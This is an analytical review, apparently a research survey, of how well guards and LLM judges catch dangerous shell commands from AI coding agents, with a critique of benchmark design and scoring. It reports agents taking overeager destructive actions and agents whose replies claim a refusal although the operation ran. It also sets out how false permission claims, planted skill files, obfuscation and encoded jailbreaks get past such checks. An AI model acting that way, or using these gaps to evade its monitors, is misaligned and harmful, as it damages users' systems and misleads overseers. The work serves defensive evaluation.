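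An agent can create the same problem by delegating work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The judge also reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results.

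### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Besides the real calls and overeager actions mentioned earlier, Anthropic tested the judge on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

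The 0.4% is about 40 calls. Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 were file searches and similar calls that never reach the judge. If many were, the false-alarm rate for shell commands could be noticeably higher.

The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. The range of about 9% to 30% given earlier is a Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion:

- (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

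With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The count of 9 is approximate. The first stage's 6.6% of 52 would be about three and a half actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The interval also assumes that the 52 actions are representative of overeager actions in general. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing.

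In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses are close to the jailbreak-style case, because the judge understood the command but reached the wrong verdict because of the surrounding words. However, the users weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a deliberately false claim of permission might mislead the judge more or less often.

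Anthropic describes only one set, the 1,000 leak attempts, as containing disguised actions, and says many of the attempts use obfuscation. The set is large enough to put the miss rate between about 4% and 7%, but Anthropic doesn't report results for the obfuscated attempts separately. Sending data to an outside address is also easier to recognise as wrong than a deletion, which may be what the user wants.

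### When the user's words are vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because 93 of the actions were edits to files inside the project, and such edits never reach the judge. The agent often made these edits because the command-line tool it expected was unavailable.

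The judge also did badly on the 160 actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopping 31.9% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 49%, roughly the same as random guessing.

Ji and colleagues do not regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Someone also had to decide what each request permitted, and another person might have labelled some actions differently. Still, the test suggests that the judge is much worse at interpreting permission when users leave the limits of a job unstated, as busy people often do. Anthropic has since changed auto mode, so the figures may no longer apply.

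### The test with 1,053 people

In the experiment, paid testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic used these results as part of its case for making auto mode the default for most paid plans in August 2026. An outside vendor changed only the text of the permission prompt, so the dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

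Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed. Having the testers review everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to recognise.

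Anthropic mentions no attempt to disguise the planted commands, either in their text or through a false explanation, so the study is evidence about tired people and undisguised commands. The study also doesn't report how many different commands the testers received. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% for auto mode depends heavily on which ones Anthropic chose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it.

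Anthropic reports a harder test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the judge against some of the attacks, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never received. In this second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though it is probably a little higher for new attacks because Anthropic had studied some of those tested. Anthropic does not say how many of the attacks relied on misleading explanations.

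In another test reported in the same post, a company called Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection attacks on three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode stops such attacks, because the models rarely followed injected instructions even without it. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded.

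### Testing agents on a real operating system

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out dangerous instructions on a working Linux system. It measured how false claims of permission affect the agent, but did not test a separate guard.

The benchmark contains 117 dangerous instructions and six repackaged versions of each, for 819 cases. A program gives the agent the instruction, runs inspection commands before and after the conversation, and compares the results. One language model judges from this evidence whether the dangerous operation took place. Another reads only the instruction and the agent's final reply and judges whether the agent said it had done what was asked. The program then restores the system so damage from one case can't affect the next.

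The two judgments differed in about 8% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. In about 3% to 5% of cases, the agent refused in its reply even though the operation had taken place. A benchmark based only on the replies would have counted these cases as safe. Human reviewers checked a sample of 351 cases and disagreed with the automated judgment of what had happened on the system in only 2% of them.

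The table shows how often dangerous operations succeeded with Hermes Agent, the second of the two agent programs that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| How the agent received the instruction | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 75.50% | 46.72% |
| With a claim that this was an authorised security exercise | 84.05% | 0.57% |
| With a claim that the system was being debugged | 79.49% | 1.71% |
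| With a planted skill file that gave the agent more authority | 82.05% | 64.10% |
| With a planted skill file that described a test environment | 83.48% | 64.67% |
| Hidden in a local file | 80.28% | 36.47% |
| Hidden on a web page | 83.19% | 30.77% |

A false claim in the request made DeepSeek somewhat more compliant, but Claude almost always refused, apparently because it treated the claim as a warning sign. Claude became more compliant too when a similar claim came from a skill file, which is a set of instructions the agent loads to learn how to do a type of task. An average over all six versions would hide that the same kind of false claim can make a model much safer or much less safe, depending on where the model encounters it.

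Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple defence with the first agent program, OpenClaw. They added a skill that requires the agent to state the concrete effect of an action before taking it, say whether that effect is harmful or the request malicious, and refuse if either is true. The share of dangerous operations that succeeded fell from 71.51% to 18.23% with DeepSeek and from 40.64% to 9.97% with Claude. The reduction was smaller for operations that read, change or delete sensitive files, where the share fell from 65.15% to 25.76% with DeepSeek and from 46.17% to 16.67% with Claude.

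The researchers tested this defence only on the 117 direct instructions, so the figures don't show whether it works against a false claim of permission. They also included no harmless tasks, so an agent that refused everything would have reduced the rate to zero. A user would need to know how many ordinary jobs the new skill causes the agent to refuse.

### Why an agent's refusals are a poor guide to a guard's

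The agent in LITMUS receives a dangerous instruction and can refuse before it writes any command, whereas a guard receives only the commands that the agent has decided to run. If the agent refuses the most blatant instructions, the dangerous commands that reach the guard may be harder to recognise, and the guard could miss a much larger share of them than if the agent had refused nothing. The agent and the guard may also fail to recognise the same dangers, especially if they use the same model.

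The simulated user in LITMUS is the attacker and confirms the instruction whenever the agent asks whether to go ahead, so a guard that asked this user to decide would stop nothing. A guard like auto mode, which looks for permission in the user's messages, might allow many of the operations because the user explicitly asked for them. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the user owns the machine and understands the consequences.

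The defence also works differently in a guard. An agent that has to state an action's effect may notice a danger it had overlooked, but a guard that reads the statement is given another explanation that could be wrong or dishonest. Anthropic removes this kind of text from its judge's input. The guard would have to work out the effect itself.

Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. When their guard received effects that the same model had predicted from the command and the files it refers to, harm fell from 17.6% to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the guard still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, the same share as without the predictions. Giving a guard predicted effects can therefore prevent a lot of damage, but in this test the guard left the harmless commands alone only when it received observed effects. Observation has limits too, because a script can behave differently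 on its next run and Caper cannot undo anything that has left the sandbox. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who exploit these limits.

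## A guard tuned and tested by the same author

Some guards try to undo any disguise before evaluating a command. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one such open-source guard and reports how it performed on obfuscated commands. Yang, an independent researcher, wrote the guard's rules, the test scenarios and the labels, and discloses adding rules after seeing the guard fail on the test.

### Rewriting before matching

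AgentTrust receives each proposed action as a record that includes its type, the tool's name and the raw command. It handles a shell command in four steps:

1. It rewrites the text into plainer variants and keeps the original.
2. It compares every version with 42 patterns that signal risk and with 170 rules, each of which carries a verdict.
3. It takes the most severe verdict that any version produces.
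4. If that verdict leaves room for doubt, it can ask an LLM judge, which is off by default.

The guard's verdicts are allow, warn, block and review (ask a person). A command with a warning still runs, so Yang counts a warning on a dangerous command as a miss. A warning on a harmless command counts as a false alarm, so the false-alarm rates may include commands that ran without interruption.

The rewriter uses nine methods. Among other things, they fill in variables defined on the same line, replace aliases with the commands they stand for, decode some encoded characters, rejoin split words, and work out a few inner commands that only print fixed text. For example, the rewriter can turn `word=hello; echo $word` into a version containing `echo hello`, which an ordinary pattern can match. It never runs any part of the command.

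Because AgentTrust keeps the original command and takes the most severe verdict, an extra rewrite can't hide a danger that a rule would have found. It can cause false alarms, since a faulty rewrite may produce a command that the shell would never run. The bigger weakness is that AgentTrust allows any command that matches no rule, unless the user has changed that setting, so a destructive command can pass if none of the nine methods undoes its disguise. In four scenarios of the first test set, the rewriter removed only the outer layer of a nested disguise.

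Yang chose text rewriting over a full parser partly because parsers are complicated and partly because developers who use them are tempted to run inner commands for better coverage. Yang expects a future version with a parser to classify about 99% of obfuscated commands correctly, but no experiment supports that figure. Li's tests of eight coding agents showed that parsers also have gaps.

### Writing rules from the test's failures

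The first test set has 300 scenarios in six categories, such as file operations and credential exposure. Yang labelled 133 of them "allow", 38 "warn" and 129 "block", and used the set to develop the rules. Many dangerous scenarios have a similar but harmless counterpart, so a guard can't succeed by spotting keywords. For example, deleting a project's downloaded packages is fine, but the same command aimed at the whole disk is not.

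AgentTrust's rules quickly came to fit these scenarios. Version 0.2, with 22 rules, matched 44.3% of the labels, and version 0.3, with 68 rules, matched 94.0%. A separate list of 50 patterns, which Yang wrote as a deliberately simple baseline, matched only 49.3%. The difference between 50 patterns and 68 rules is too small to explain that gap. A more likely reason is that Yang developed the rules with the scenarios at hand. Yang set aside 96 of the 300 scenarios for testing, but the published scores cover all 300.

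Yang wrote the second set of 630 scenarios after freezing the rules of version 0.4, so the first run on it would have been a fair test of those rules. But whenever a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and left the scenario in the test. The published scores, 96.7% overall and about 93% on obfuscated commands, come from the patched guard. Yang says they do not measure performance on unseen commands.

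Suppose a guard misjudges 20 of 100 new commands. If its author writes rules that correct 15 of those errors and retests it on the same commands, the score rises from 80% to 95%, but the guard might still make nearly 20 errors on the next 100 new commands. Some of the new rules will probably catch related commands, but the retest doesn't measure how many. The risk of an inflated score is greater with disguised commands, because a new rule may match one disguised string without undoing the method that produced it.

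Yang does not report the first-run score or the number of rules added afterwards. The version history does not show either figure, since it lists 170 rules for both version 0.4 and version 0.5, the version Yang tested.

A month later, in a second paper titled *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) ran the 170 rules on 189 new actions. A second person had labelled these actions independently and mostly agreed with the original labels. The rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless ones.

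This was not a test of disguises. About half of the set consists of attacks and similar cases in which the danger depends on purpose or destination, such as an upload that could be routine or theft. Still, the rules judged only 73% correctly in the category that Yang considers easiest for them, which suggests that ambiguous purpose does not account for the whole drop. (Judging by the percentages, that category has only about 22 actions.)

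In a fairer test of adding rules from the same paper, Yang wrote extra rules for cloud services using separate development examples, then scored them on the 189 actions. The guard still missed 33.3% of the dangerous actions, down from 52.9%, with no change in false alarms. New rules can therefore help with commands their author has not seen.

In the second paper, Yang first describes the 630 scenarios as "held back from tuning" and only later repeats that the rules had been patched after failures on those scenarios. A reader who stopped at the first description would mistake the result for a score on unseen commands.

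### Four rules for invented domain names

In scenarios about stolen data, Yang often used invented names such as `evil.com` for the destination. Four of AgentTrust's rules match these names. Yang keeps these rules in a separate file that the guard does not load in normal use. On the 300 scenarios, AgentTrust scored 95.0% without the rules and 97.0% with them, a difference of six scenarios. On the 189 later actions, it scored 48.1% without them and 47.6% with them, so the gain did not carry over.

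Yang uses the lower figure as the headline for the 300 scenarios but is less consistent about the 630. Their score is 96.7% in the main results and 95.4% in the comparison with other guards, a difference of eight scenarios. Yang doesn't explain the difference in the first paper, but in the second attributes it to the four rules and to clearing the session history between scenarios. If the rules did contribute, the 96.7% includes their effect, which Yang excluded from the headline figure for the 300 scenarios, and 95.4% is the figure to compare with 95.0%. The instructions for reproducing the 96.7% point to the program that produced the 95.4%.

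### What the obfuscation score covers

Yang's counts of obfuscated scenarios in the five batches add up to 120, but Yang gives the total as about 95. Yang also writes that about 15% of the scenarios are obfuscated, which would be about 95 of the 630, so the stated total may be an estimate that nobody checked against the batches.

| Batch | Obfuscated scenarios | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial probe | 30 | 100% |
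| Real-world v1 | 15 | not given |
| Real-world v2 | 15 | 93.3% |
| Real-world 200A | 30 | 93.3% |
| Real-world 200B | 30 | 93.3% |

AgentTrust got 100 out of 105 right, or about 95%, across the four batches with a published score. It also judged everything in the v1 batch correctly, so including that batch gives 115 out of 120, or about 96%. The published total of about 93% matches only the three batches that contain errors, so correcting the arithmetic would raise the guard's score slightly.

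The small batches make the scores uncertain. A score of 93.3% on 30 scenarios means 28 correct, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 79% to 98%. That interval assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of disguises and that nobody changed the guard in response to them. Yang chose the scenarios by hand and patched the rules, so the true rate on new disguises could be below the interval.

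The obfuscation score counts every correct verdict, so it also isn't a catch rate. The adversarial probe includes eight disguised harmless commands that the guard should allow and three scenarios that call for a warning. Including harmless commands is a strength of the test, since Liu and colleagues' obfuscation test had none. AgentTrust judged all eight correctly, but with so few cases, its false-alarm rate on such commands could still be as high as 32%.

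Yang also tested the guard with the rewriter switched off. On the 630 scenarios, the miss rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%, or from 22 to 54 of the 344 dangerous actions. This is the paper's best evidence that rewriting before matching works, because nothing else changed.

However, the numbers don't support Yang's claim that the rewriter was responsible for all of the guard's success on obfuscated scenarios. The guard judged between 88 and 115 of these scenarios correctly, depending on which total is right, and switching the rewriter off left it with 32 fewer correct verdicts. More than half of its correct verdicts on obfuscated scenarios therefore probably didn't depend on rewriting. In some of these cases, the right verdict was to allow the command. In others, the disguise presumably left enough of the original text for a rule to match.

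The test does not cover effects that an agent builds up over several steps. AgentTrust has a component that looks for seven dangerous sequences, but it did not change either score because the test clears the history after each scenario. Yang reports this as a gap in the test.

### Comparison with other guards

Yang ran three other guards on both sets: the list of 50 patterns, NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots), and DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model given a short prompt to return a verdict. NeMo Guardrails also used DeepSeek-V3 as its model.

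| Guard | Missed, 300 set | False alarms, 300 set | Accuracy, 300 set | Missed, 630 set | False alarms, 630 set | Accuracy, 630 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 37.9% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.0% | 96.2% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted directly | 2.3% | 7.5% | 82.3% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 85.1% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% | 6.4% | 2.1% | 95.4% |
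| AgentTrust with LLM judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 90.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust on both sets, although Yang describes AgentTrust as better "on every dimension". On the 630 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 missed 6 of the 344 dangerous actions and AgentTrust missed 22. DeepSeek-V3 also raised six false alarms to AgentTrust's four, so it made 12 errors of these two kinds and AgentTrust made 26.

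AgentTrust's higher accuracy comes mainly from the verdicts between allowing and blocking. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts differed from 53 of the 300 labels, but only 13 of these were misses or false alarms. In the other 40, it either gave a different verdict on an action labelled "warn" or sent a dangerous action for review instead of blocking it. Yang developed AgentTrust's rules to reproduce these labels, while DeepSeek-V3 had only a short prompt. AgentTrust's balanced accuracy, which excludes the "warn" scenarios, is about one percentage point higher than DeepSeek-V3's on the 300 scenarios and nearly two points lower on the 630.

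Yang does not give the other guards' scores on the obfuscated scenarios. But DeepSeek-V3, which had no rewriter, missed only six dangerous actions in the whole set of 630, so it missed at most six disguised ones. Liu and colleagues' LLM judge also caught nearly all of the disguised commands in their test. AgentTrust's clearest advantage is speed, at about 2 milliseconds per action against 1.3 seconds.

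Yang planned to include Llama Guard 3 but never ran it, because the service that hosts it was unreachable from mainland China without a proxy. The paper's introduction still claims that simple obfuscation defeats the text patterns used by guards including Llama Guard. Llama Guard is a trained model rather than a list of patterns, and Yang has no results to support the claim. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, it caught most of the disguised commands.

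### Why NeMo Guardrails blocked almost everything

NeMo Guardrails allowed only 5 of the 133 harmless actions in the 300 set. Yang writes that this is "not a tuning artifact" and blames the design, which NVIDIA intended for moderating chat, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm.

The table gives a reason to doubt this, because DeepSeek-V3 raised false alarms on 96.2% of harmless actions inside NeMo Guardrails but on 7.5% when Yang prompted it directly. The model could evidently recognise most harmless actions, so the extra false alarms inside NeMo Guardrails must have come from the prompt, which Yang wrote for this test, from the information the model received, or from how the software handled its answers.

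Yang used a feature that NVIDIA documents in *LLM Self-Check*. The software inserts the input into a prompt that asks a model whether to block it. "Yes" means block and "no" means allow. NVIDIA warns that the results depend strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and offers its example prompts only as a starting point. One of them has the model block any input that contains code, which would stop practically every shell command.

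Yang's paper does not print the prompt for NeMo Guardrails, so it doesn't show whether that prompt had a similar rule. It does print the prompt for AgentTrust's own judge, and that prompt lists reading project files, running tests and standard development tasks as safe. Leaving out a sentence like that could raise the false-alarm rate considerably.

A fault in the setup could also explain the result. NVIDIA's current software treats an empty answer as unsafe and blocks the input. If the version Yang used did the same, a model that often returned nothing would have looked like an extremely cautious guard. Confusing "yes" with "no" would not explain the result, because the guard would then have allowed the dangerous actions, and it missed none.

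Yang's result therefore shows that one configuration of NeMo Guardrails was useless for checking commands, but not that its design was the cause. Liu and colleagues also tested NeMo Guardrails, using Qwen3-Coder-30B as its model, and they group it with their other guards that use Qwen3-Coder-30B because all of them would share that model's biases. Yang could test whether the design was the cause by giving NeMo Guardrails the direct prompt, changed only to ask for yes or no, and saving the model's raw answers. If it still blocked nearly everything, the design would be a much better explanation.

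### Adding the LLM judge

In the combined version that Yang tested, a "block" from the rules is final. DeepSeek-V3 checks everything else, and the more severe of the two verdicts applies. On the 300 scenarios, adding DeepSeek-V3 reduced misses from 5.4% to 0.8% (six more dangerous actions caught) but increased false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% (nine more). On the 630 scenarios, it caught 21 more dangerous actions and raised only five more false alarms.

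Yang recommends this version for work with production data, where a miss can be irreversible, and the rules alone for everyday programming, where interruptions annoy people. That is sensible advice, but the median check time understates the delay in real use. It was only 8.6 milliseconds across the 630 scenarios because the rules immediately blocked so many of them. Most of a real agent's commands are harmless and would go to the judge, which took about 1.6 seconds on average.

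Accuracy on the 630 scenarios fell from 95.4% to 90.5%, even though misses and false alarms together dropped from 26 to 10, because other disagreements rose from 3 to 50. Most of these probably involve actions that Yang labelled "warn" and the judge would have stopped. A developer would notice those interruptions, but they are less serious than letting a deletion through. Yang instead attributes the fall to extra false alarms outweighing the misses avoided, on the grounds that both sets contain more safe actions than dangerous ones, but the 630 scenarios include 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones.

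Yang also tried asking the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms. But it would do little against a new disguise, because a command that matches no rule gets "allow" and never reaches the judge.

In the second paper, the judge can overrule an "allow" from the rules if its stated confidence is high enough. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, misses on the 630 scenarios fell from 6.1% to 0.9% with no extra false alarms. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand and reports the best setting for each test set, so this result may be optimistic too. On the 189 new actions, the combination was only about 78% accurate because it kept the rules' false alarms. The strongest judge alone was about 85% accurate.

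### What a first run would have added

Yang's disclosures make most of these checks possible. Yang explains the patching, separates the rules that fit the invented names from the others, and reports components that made no difference. The code, scenarios and labels are also published.

By comparison, *AgentGuard* (2026) takes the safer approach of setting aside test tasks before writing any guardrails. It uses 642 recorded failures of coding agents, covering 382 tasks, from an existing collection. It holds out 100 of the tasks and bases its 15 guardrails on the failures in the other 282. The held-out tasks come from the same collection, so they may resemble the others, but no guardrail was written in response to a failure in the test tasks.

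Yang could have saved the guard's verdicts on the 630 scenarios before changing any rules. The difference between that score and the final 96.7% would show how much patching contributed. A separate first-run score for the obfuscated scenarios would show how well the nine rewriting methods handled disguises before Yang added rules in response to them.

These figures may still be recoverable. Yang has already run several old versions of AgentTrust on the 300 scenarios, and anyone could run version 0.4 on the 630 if the released version contains the frozen rules. However, the same person would still have written both the disguises and the rewriter. A stronger test would use disguises written by someone who had not seen AgentTrust's code, apply them to both dangerous and harmless commands, and include the plain version of each command for comparison. Yang would need to publish the first result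 before fixing anything.

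## What a default-settings comparison can show

AgentTrust did much worse on Yang's later test set than on the 630 scenarios. The patched rules explain some of the gap, but the two sets also contain different kinds of action. A guard's overall score depends on that mix and on the guard's settings, and many comparisons test each guard at only one setting, often the default.

### How the mix of commands determines the score

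Suppose a benchmark sorts its dangerous commands into *k* categories. A guard's overall miss rate is then

- *M* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

where each *w* is a category's share of the dangerous commands and each *m* is the guard's miss rate in that category. If a category's share is zero, its term disappears, and the guard gets the same score whether it would catch every command of that kind or none.

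Take two imaginary guards. Guard A misses 2% of plain destructive commands and 60% of disguised ones, while guard B misses 6% and 10%.

| Disguised share of the dangerous commands | Guard A misses | Guard B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 10.0% |

If *s* is the share of commands that are disguised, the two guards tie when 2 + 58*s* = 6 + 4*s*, which gives *s* = 4/54, or about 7.4%. Guard A wins on any benchmark with a smaller share and loses on any with a larger one.

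No single share of disguised commands is right for every reader, because accidental destructive commands are seldom disguised, while an attacker can disguise every command. Publishing the miss rate for each category lets readers weight the rates by the shares that fit their own situation.

A benchmark of plain commands can still put limits on a guard's overall miss rate when some commands are disguised. If a fraction *s* of dangerous commands are disguised and a guard misses a fraction *m* of the plain ones, its overall miss rate lies between (1 − *s*)*m*, if it catches every disguised command, and (1 − *s*)*m* + *s*, if it catches none. With 20% disguised, guard A's miss rate is between 1.6% and 21.6% and guard B's is between 4.8% and 24.8%, so the ranges mostly overlap. Guard A's miss rate on plain commands is four percentage points lower than guard B's, but that guarantees a lower overall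 miss rate only if fewer than about 3.8% of dangerous commands are disguised.

Real guards can differ as sharply as these two. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on chat jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request. PromptGuard, a small model that screens prompts, caught 53.5% of the attacks on one chatbot overall, including all of those that used either of two role-play templates but none of those in Base64, a way of encoding text. Llama Guard 4, which had the advantage of also checking the chatbot's replies, caught all the Base64 prompts but only 49% of those that used one of the templates. On a mixture of prompts using that template and prompts in Base64, PromptGuard would catch more than Llama Guard 4 until the Base64 prompts made up about a third of the total.

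These are chat prompts, so the numbers don't apply to shell commands. But testing only the role-play templates would not have revealed that PromptGuard misses every encoded prompt.

The same formula applies to false alarms, using categories of harmless commands. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 harmless prompts, 900 of them ordinary instructions and the rest role-play. None was in Base64, so blocking all encoded text would not have raised a guard's false-alarm rate.

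### What zero misses in a small category proves

Publishing a score for each category means that each score rests on fewer cases. If a guard's true miss rate is *p* and the *n* cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A guard that misses nothing in 30 cases could still have a miss rate of about 10%. It takes about 300 cases without a miss to bring the bound down to 1%.

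*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a guard that blocked all 32 obfuscated actions in a test, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such actions is about 9%. The test included 280 attacks, but the other 248 provide little evidence about obfuscation.

The guard's miss rate on new disguises could be even higher than 9%, because that figure is valid only if nobody adjusted the guard in response to the test. Fokou's first runs exposed gaps, and the published scores come from a version with extra rules, including 17 new patterns for attacks through the shell.

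The bound also fails if many of the cases are near copies. Li's ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 active cases, which would put its miss rate below 0.1%. But those cases exploited only 17 separate flaws in the eight products Li tested. If the sample size should reflect how many different ways of failing the test covers, *n* is closer to 17 and the bound is about 16%.

### Looking for what a benchmark leaves out

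The formula can only include categories that somebody has thought of. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, propose a method called SafeAudit for estimating how much unsafe behaviour an existing benchmark fails to cover. It works in four steps:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe action, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together deal with the cases, and people remove duplicates. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment.
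2. A model lists sequences of tool calls that an agent might make in the same environment and identifies where each could go wrong. It turns 25 of these patterns into 500 test cases.
3. The program adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and reruns the cases. Another model judges the result, and the program removes every case that has become safe.
4. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that remain unsafe after the last rule.

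In one example used to guide the generator, a user asks an agent to forward a financial report to the "billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the report to the contractor because that name came first. A benchmark rule against clicking suspicious links would not prevent this.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 12 environments from three benchmarks, with three agent models. The share of unsafe patterns left uncovered ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. Their main claim is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% uncovered, but the share is below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model, including all 12 from AgentHarm.

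The uncovered rate also depends heavily on the agent. On the same benchmark, the rate in the email environment was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with the stronger GPT-5, which seems to apply the rules to situations they don't mention. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three original models at harmless tasks, had the lowest average rate, possibly because an agent that fails to finish a job also does less damage.

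For two other reasons, the rates are hard to read as the share of real accidents that a benchmark misses. First, the generator is instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which pushes the rate up. Second, when Chen and colleagues checked whether the leftover cases were new, they found that in most environments more than half matched no pattern in the benchmark. The rest were variations on known patterns that the agent got wrong despite the rules.

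The 12 environments cover areas such as email, travel, health and online shopping, and none of them is a shell. The rules are in the agent's own instructions instead of in a separate guard. The figures therefore don't show how many kinds of destructive command are missing from any test of command guards.

The method would transfer fairly easily. A researcher could write rules that block every dangerous command in a benchmark, freeze the rules, generate more commands, confirm their effects in a sandbox, and count how many the rules allow. ShellSieve already does something similar when it searches for commands that get past a denylist.

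### One setting for each guard

A comparison at default settings tests each guard at only one operating point. Fokou's results show how far a guard can move from that point when a user changes a single option.

Parallax first checks an action against fixed policies. It then applies pattern rules and a trained classifier, and passes some actions on to an LLM judge or a person. By default, the classifier skips seven kinds of action, including writing files, deleting files and sending email, and the judge handles them instead. At the maximum-security setting, the classifier checks every action.

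| | Default | Maximum security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked (of 280) | 277 | 280 |
| Obfuscated attacks blocked (of 32) | 32 | 32 |
| Harmless actions blocked (of 50) | 0 | 18 |

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms. It was trained on examples of prompt injection, which is text that contains hidden instructions, but Fokou applied it to the contents of files, emails and web requests. It labelled many harmless ones as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. Raising its threshold would not have removed these errors, because their confidence was already at the maximum.

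A tester who used only the default setting would have missed this weakness, and one who used only the stricter setting might have concluded that Parallax is unusable.

For shell commands, the two columns describe the same setting, because shell commands are not among the seven kinds that skip the classifier. The remaining four false alarms occurred because the LLM judge blocked commands it had allowed in the default run, which Fokou attributes to randomness in the judge's answers. The absence of false alarms in the default run is therefore partly due to luck, and comparisons of guards that contain a language model should include several runs of each guard.

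A short test can also miss a limit in the default settings. Parallax's judge is limited to 100 checks a day, after which the guard relies on its policies, pattern rules and classifier. In the run where Parallax blocked every attack, the judge made 73 of the 280 blocks. An agent that edits files all day could use up the judge's 100 checks, and Fokou gives no scores for the guard after that happens.

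### Arguments for and against testing at default settings

Many people never change the default settings, so a test at the defaults measures the protection those people get. The number of such people varies by product. By Anthropic's count, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own allow rule for the shell, so at most about half were using the default permission rules unchanged.

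Using default settings also limits the tester's freedom. Someone who can adjust every guard can search for settings that make a favoured guard win, perhaps without meaning to. Other people can repeat a test that uses the defaults, and a vendor can hardly complain that the tester configured its product badly.

But default settings can leave out much of what a product offers. Zhu and colleagues examined ten types of security mechanism in 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 cases of an agent having one of them. In 109 of those cases, the mechanism is off until the user turns it on. A test of these agents as shipped would miss more than half of their confirmed mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing mechanisms switched on and off.

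In the four products whose denylist can be switched off, turning it on reduced the share of attack effects that occurred from 41.7% to 1.3%. The other two products, Codex and the open-source agent gptme, always enforce a denylist of their own, so they could be tested only as shipped. Attack effects occurred in 10% of the checks for Codex and 40% for gptme. Since the first four products had rates of 40% to 47% with no denylist active, gptme's built-in list appears to have made little difference on these tasks.

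Ranking all six on these figures would mostly compare their lists. In Claude Code, for example, the user supplies the patterns, so its result depends on how well the tester chose them.

The attacks in these tests planted text in the project that falsely described deleting a database table or copying a signing key as a necessary validation step. A denylist doesn't take this text as input, so the text can't change which commands it blocks.

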